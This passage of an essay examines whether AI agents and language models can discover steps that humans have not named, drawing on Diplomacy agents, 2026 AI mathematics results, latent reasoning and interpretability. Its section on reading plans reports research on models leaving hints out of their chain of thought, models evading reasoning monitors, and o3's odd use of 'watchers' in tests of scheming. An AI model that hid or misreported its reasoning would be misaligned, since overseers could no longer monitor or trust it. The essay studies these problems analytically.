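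Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept self-play but tied it to human habits. Their agent, Diplodocus, maximises

expected score − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

where π is the set of probabilities with which a player chooses its orders, τ is the same for a network that imitates human players, and D measures how far apart they are. The number λ sets the price of being unusual. If people would choose certain orders 1 percent of the time and the agent always chooses them, D is about 4.6. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.46, nearly half of the score for an outright win. With λ at 0.0001, it is negligible. During training, Diplodocus assumes that players vary in how closely they follow human habits. When it plays real games it uses a low λ for its own moves after the first turn, so it expects others to behave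 much like people while it is fairly free to do what works.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six humans, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. Two of the agents were versions of Diplodocus, which differed in how closely the simulated players in training had to follow human habits.

| Agent | How it trained | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
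|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, close to human habits | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, with a looser tie to human habits | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned the best reply to imitated humans | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play only | 13% | 32 |

The scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the table does not show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. Three expert players reviewed the agents' games without knowing which agent was which, and all three said they would most like to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus. Later in 2022, Meta presented Cicero, which added a language model so that it could also negotiate in messages.

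These results suggest that human steps are useful because other people know them, apart from any computation they save. When a shop owner advertises a job, applicants expect an interview, an offer and a wage without anyone explaining the arrangement. An agent that invented a better way of getting work done would have to explain it to every worker, accountant and tax office. Opponents are more likely to know how to counter a familiar strategy, but partners are also more likely to know how to cooperate with it. An unnamed step that needs human cooperation may therefore be worth little at first. This disadvantage does not apply to steps that need no cooperation, such as an unusual but profitable way of timing orders.

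Unfamiliar strategies probably hurt an agent more in Diplomacy without messages than in business, where it can explain what it proposes. Human conventions are also an advantage only when most players are human. SearchBot's model of human play was almost useless against six copies of DORA. If AI systems came to do most of the buying and selling in some market, people might have to learn the systems' habits. This would require the systems to share habits, which two runs of DORA did not. Language models are more likely to share them because they learned from much the same human text. In Vending-Bench Arena, competing models agreed on prices by email almost immediately.

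### From boards to businesses

AlphaGo Zero knew the rules of Go exactly, so it could work out the position that any series of moves would produce. Without search, its network had a rating of 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan's. With search, the system reached 5,185. An agent deciding whether to hire has only a rough model of what each step would lead to. The rules of business also change, sometimes because someone finds a profitable way around them.

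Practice also takes far longer. Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco ran for five months before it was clear that its first approach was losing money. Running 4.9 million trials of that length one after another would take about two million years. An agent could practise in a simulated market instead, but the simulated customers, suppliers and officials would have to behave like real ones. Self-play can't supply them, because copies of the agent behave like the agent. Diplodocus learned to imitate people from records of human games, and a market simulator would need records of human behaviour too. So an agent would still have to learn from people before it could discover new ways of dealing with them through mass practice.

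Every finished game of Go also has a definite winner. Success is almost as clear when the goal is money, and less clear when it is influence. Even a bank balance can look healthy for weeks after a bad decision, as when Andon Labs' café in Stockholm saved money by no longer ordering food.

Silver and Hassabis proposed applying similar methods to protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. In these problems the laws of physics stay fixed, and a computer can sometimes test a candidate with little computation. According to *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, games are still a rare example of machine discoveries changing how people solve problems. But a route to power could start in a field with game-like features. If a company's AI system found a better battery material by a method that nobody had a word for, the company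 would have a real lead over its rivals. It would then have to deal with people again to patent the material, borrow money, hire staff and find customers.

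## Whether language models go beyond steps humans have named

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, so human ideas about Go could not limit it. Language models train first on human writing, which may limit them to ideas people have already had. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and the best evidence so far comes from mathematics.

### The case for a ceiling

The best-known argument that imitating people limits what a language model can do comes from Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that imitation can make a model competent at many things. But they point out that the training data doesn't contain theorems or technologies nobody has discovered yet, and they think developers are running out of high-quality data that could still improve a strong model.

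Silver and Sutton also see a limit in the training that follows, in which people often rate a model's answers by how good they look, before anyone has tried them. They argue that a model trained this way can't learn a strategy that its raters undervalue. Suppose experienced shopkeepers rate business plans, and all of them think that hiring beginners wastes money. The model will learn not to propose it, even for a shop where it would increase profit. If the reward were the shop's profit after six months, the model could learn that hiring beginners works there. So human ratings can prevent even revaluation, the most modest kind of novelty.

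*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. Felin and Holweg (2024) make a similar argument about flight in *Theory Is All You Need*. Before the Wright brothers, many experts wrote that heavier-than-air flight was impossible, and a language model trained on that writing would have agreed with them.

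Others emphasise that models borrow their concepts. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, compare language models to writing and libraries, which pass on what people have found. They asked children, adults and models to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The ruler was the object most associated with drawing, but the teapot had a round base that could be traced. Children and adults mostly chose the teapot, and the models of the time did worse.

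A mathematician writing in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* thinks today's AI could have sped up the invention of compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI machine build an image from far fewer scans, but would not have known to ask the right questions. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) likewise lists creating concepts among the contributions that deserve human credit. The first is an expert's opinion and the second is a proposal for judging papers, so neither is a test of what models can do.

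### Ways past it

These arguments are strongest against a model that only imitates. One reply is that even such a model can recombine the facts and methods in the text it learned from. Nobody has read everything, so that text includes some that no one has considered together.

Another reply is that developers now train models on results as well as on text. Silver and Sutton themselves describe AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. They think this kind of learning is the way past the ceiling. They expect it to be slower where actions take time; an AI-designed drug, for example, still needs real trials.

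Reinforcement learning that starts from human text still explores mostly near human habits. AlphaGo's move 37 was a single choice that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making. In a hundred million attempts, a program that chose like a human would make such a choice about 10,000 times, often enough to learn that it works. But a strategy that needs six unlikely choices in a row, each with a 1 percent chance, has a one in a trillion chance of occurring, and a hundred million attempts would probably never produce it. Training on results therefore finds single surprising moves much more easily than long sequences in which every step looks wrong, unless the early steps bring their own reward.

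A model can also add to its vocabulary while it works. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) told GPT-3 that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down very fast, and the model then used the invented verb in a sensible sentence. An agent could do the same with a trick it discovers. If the trick consists of five steps from a vocabulary of 50, the agent would have to search among 50⁵, or about 312 million, sequences to find it again. Once the trick has a name, it becomes the 51st word, and the agent can pick it in one step. But the agent has to store the name and remember to use it, and agents can lose track of their notes, as Luna, the shop manager, did with its own staff handbook.

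### Measured novelty

Several studies have compared ideas from models with ideas from people. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 language technology researchers to write one project proposal each. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Without knowing which were which, 79 experts reviewed the proposals and rated their novelty on a ten-point scale. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 and the human ideas 4.84.

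The three authors then tested the quality of the ideas in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). In that study, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and 58 experts reviewed the resulting papers. After the ideas were carried out, scores fell more for the model's ideas than for the human ones on every measure, including novelty, which closed the gap between them and in some cases reversed it. Similarly, the agents running shops had plausible plans but predicted the results badly.

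Some ideas from language models that seem new also come from existing work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 AI-written research proposals. The experts judged that 24 percent paraphrased or borrowed heavily from existing work. A reviewer who has not read the original may score such a proposal as new.

Language models show a different weakness on tests of everyday creativity. *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bellemare-Pepin et al., 2026) used a test in which people name ten words as different from one another as possible. Some models beat the average of 100,000 people, but the more creative half of those people had a higher average score than every model. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) gave standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. The models' answers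 were much more alike than the people's were, even though different companies built the models.

Having similar ideas is a disadvantage when models compete. If the agents running ten shops all think of the same clever promotion, none of them gains much from it. But all of these studies measure what a model proposes when someone asks for ideas, without letting it test them and try again, so they provide little evidence about what a model could find with many attempts and a reliable way to score them.

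### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics allows that kind of test, because a program can check each step of a proof. By early 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős marked as solved, but according to Scientific American they did so mostly by finding solutions that people had already published. The First Proof project then set ten research problems, which its organisers chose because they needed some originality, Scientific American reports. The Sociable reports that leading models confidently offered proofs of all ten, of which two held up under expert review.

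Later that year, an AI model solved an Erdős problem using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to it, according to Quanta Magazine. Within days, mathematicians were solving other important problems with related techniques, and within weeks they had substantially improved on the model's result.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the main figures. OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 of them, or about 9 percent. OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. About a fifth of the results are counterexamples, and most of the rest are general proofs. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

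The results have astonished mathematicians, but their first comments on the methods mostly describe known ideas applied in new places. The most famous result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1 lie on its centre line, where the real part is 1/2. The new paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier proofs could exclude only a narrowing region at the strip's edge. The paper does contain a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, was surprised that such a result was possible at all, because he thinks nobody imagined proving it without also proving the full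 hypothesis.

Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians who responded to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found his own work in two of the solutions. Both use his favourite trick, replacing a geometric space with an object from a different field, on problems that he says could hardly be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes an OpenAI proof that builds on his own 2016 theorem and gets further with techniques that he thinks specialists in two other fields probably already knew.

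Other results look more like revaluation. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Leech and colleagues explain that the same question about fractions stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers inside the fractions in the required way. The model's proof avoids that definition. Quanta Magazine reports that AI also found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist, and people now think the paper was wrong. Felin and Holweg's argument about flight would lead one to expect that a model would not go against the human record, but here one did.

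According to News.at's *Mathematik und KI*, Calegari finds some outstanding ideas in the release as a whole, but also bad writing, some errors, and careless crediting of earlier work. Poor crediting makes it harder for readers to tell new ideas from borrowed ones.

None of these comments identifies a concept that mathematicians previously had no way of expressing. This is only weak evidence that the papers don't contain one, since most of the comments came within days and the papers will take months or years to digest. The lack of such a concept also wouldn't put the model below most mathematicians, who, according to a common saying that Sauer repeats, have only a few tricks that they apply again and again.

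The roughly 3,600 problems that the model did not solve might be more informative. If it failed mostly on problems that existing methods can't solve, that would support the view that it is limited to those methods, whereas failures scattered at random would suggest that it needed more computing time. Henry Wilton, another mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts, complains that OpenAI has not explained how it selected the problems. OpenAI also has not said enough about how it trained the model for outsiders to tell how much of the results came from human text and how much from practice.

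### What remains unverified

About 42 percent of the results, or 300 according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), come with a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI acknowledges that the proofs without Lean code may contain errors. By October 10, it had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent mathematicians who advised on the release have not endorsed the findings.

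A Lean proof can also be correct but prove the wrong statement. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. They see little room for error in the zeta result, whose formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. The proof about fractions depends on two other results in the release that were still unconfirmed.

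OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, shows the difficulty. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the proof's Lean code does not match the argument in the paper, although Hansen thinks the code solves the problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* also reports that OpenAI is withholding a 1,147-page proof of another famous claim, about Yang–Mills theory, while a committee of physicists examines it.

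The largest claim came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a four-page announcement with 17 million lines of Lean. If the proof contains an important new concept, people may take a long time to find it. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* points out that a proof can be valid without giving insight into why the result is true.

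### Whether models plan in words

The argument so far has considered only the steps a model writes down, but a model also does a great deal of computation before each word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model had identified "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the internal signal for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The model had planned ahead without writing its plan down, but the plan was still an ordinary word.

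In the same paper, a model misdescribed its own method of addition. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the rough size of the answer and separately worked out the last digit, then combined the two. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schools teach. People can easily describe the method it actually used, so it isn't an unnamed step, but the model's explanation did not reveal it.

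Some researchers have tried to remove words from a model's reasoning altogether. A language model normally uses its internal state to choose one token, then reads that token back in before choosing the next. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) describe a system called Coconut, which instead feeds the internal state, a long list of numbers, straight back into the model. They first trained GPT-2, by then an old and small model, on reasoning written out in words, and then gradually replaced the written steps with these "continuous thoughts".

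| Task | Correct with written reasoning | Correct with Coconut | Tokens used, written | Tokens used, Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic problems | 42.9% | 34.1% | 25.0 | 8.2 |
| Simple logic | 98.8% | 99.8% | 92.5 | 9.0 |
| Logic that requires searching | 77.5% | 97.0% | 49.4 | 14.2 |

Reasoning with lists of numbers instead of written steps helped most on problems where the model had to search for a path through a network of invented categories. A list of numbers can represent several possible paths at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one. Written reasoning was still better on arithmetic.

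Coconut is evidence that a model can reason usefully in a form no one can read directly, but not that the model's thoughts contain new concepts, because they began as replacements for human sentences. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) took a different approach with a larger model of 3.5 billion parameters. The model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces each word, so it can think for longer without writing more.

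Silver and Sutton expect such methods to improve, because they think it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for computation. That is plausible, but a more efficient medium could still express the same concepts, just as a shop owner can write the same plan to hire help in shorthand instead of full sentences.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examines how much of an ordinary model's internal activity is close to words. It introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that the lens measures how an internal activation affects what the model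 eventually says, averaged over many contexts. If a pattern of activity tends to make the model more likely to say "rabbit" at some later point, the lens identifies it as the concept "rabbit", even when the model doesn't go on to say the word.

The concepts the lens finds make up what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. They report that the model can describe these concepts, reason with them deliberately and use them flexibly, while most of its processing happens automatically outside the J-space. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think underlies conscious thought in people. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who work on that theory, describe the finding as limited to a band of the model's intermediate layers. Their commentary is not fully independent, since Anthropic changed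 its report partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model.

If the finding holds up, it supports the idea that models plan with inherited concepts. The part of the model that does the deliberate work seems to hold concepts that have words, even when the model is not writing. But the lens finds patterns by their effect on words, so it would miss a concept that never makes any particular word more likely. It would also miss an unnamed planning step, unless that step resembled something with a name. The method can't show whether the automatic processing outside the J-space is mostly grammar and spelling or includes steps of this kind.

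### Reading a plan

One advantage of a plan made of human concepts is that people can read it. If an agent writes "email the other shops and agree a minimum price" in its notes, the shop owner can stop it before it sends any emails. Without a translation, she could not understand the coded task language that Pang and colleagues' robot learned. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

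How much people can learn from a model's written reasoning depends on what they are looking for. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the models changed their answers to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time.

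A model can easily use a hint to a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but it can't easily follow a long plan that way. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that written reasoning is much more revealing when a task is too hard to do without it. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) also found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that most leading models were fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. These results are encouraging for monitoring plans that take months, as long as models keep writing them out. All of these studies tested models from 2025.

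Models can also use words to mean something other than what readers think. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that OpenAI's o3 used some ordinary words, such as "watchers", in unusual ways in its reasoning. If a model kept using a familiar word for an action that humans haven't named, readers might not notice that the word had a different meaning.

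Even a correct proof may not show how the model thought of it, and the public has seen very little of the model's reasoning behind the mathematical results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI published summaries for only ten of the 372 sets of results, and people edited the zeta paper to make it easier to read. Yuen found the document explaining the reasoning behind the quantum proof "interesting but opaque".

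### Recognising a step without a name

A step is unnamed only if existing words are not enough to plan with it, and researchers could test that. Suppose an agent makes an unusually large profit from how it orders stock. Researchers could describe its method in ordinary words to a second agent, or to an experienced shop owner, who had never seen it. If either could then get the same result, existing words were enough. If they first had to study many examples, as the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves, the agent had probably found a step that existing words did not cover.

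Repetition would also be evidence of a new step, because a real step turns up in many plans, with a recognisable start and end, rather than once by luck. In mathematics, the equivalent is whether other people build on an idea, and four other papers in OpenAI's release already cite the zeta result. Researchers could also look inside a model for a recurring pattern of activity that does not correspond to any word but changes the model's plans when altered.

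To test whether a language model is limited to concepts humans have named, researchers could train one only on texts written before a certain concept had a name, then give it problems that the concept would help with. If the model came up with the concept, its vocabulary would not have limited it in that case. The texts would have to contain no trace of the later idea, and a model trained on so much less writing might fail just because it was weaker.

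Nobody has reported an agent using a step that clearly passes such tests in business or politics. How much that tells us depends on how likely people were to notice one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the agents in some market use an unnamed step. If people reading the agents' records would have a 20 percent chance of spotting it and they find nothing, the observer's estimate should fall only to about 44 percent. If they would have a 95 percent chance of spotting it, the estimate should fall to about 5 percent.

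The current chance of noticing an unnamed step is probably closer to the lower figure. The reports on shops and fundraisers mostly cover behaviour that already has a name. Mathematicians look much more carefully, but they see only the problems the model solved, in papers written for people to read. A company whose agent had found a profitable unnamed step might also keep it secret.
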